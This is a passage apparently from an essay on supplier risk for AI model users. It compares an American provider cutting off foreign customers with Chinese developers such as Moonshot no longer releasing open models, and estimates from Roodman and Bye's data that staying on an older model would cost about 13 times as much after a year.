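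The user also has to consider the risk that relations with the supplier get worse. An American company could cut off its foreign customers overnight, while a Chinese one could stop publishing new models. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese developers were starting to keep their best models to themselves, though Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro in November. If Moonshot stopped, its foreign users could keep K3.1 Pro. But at the average rate in Roodman and Bye's data, a year later they would be paying 13 times as much as users of the newest models for the same work.
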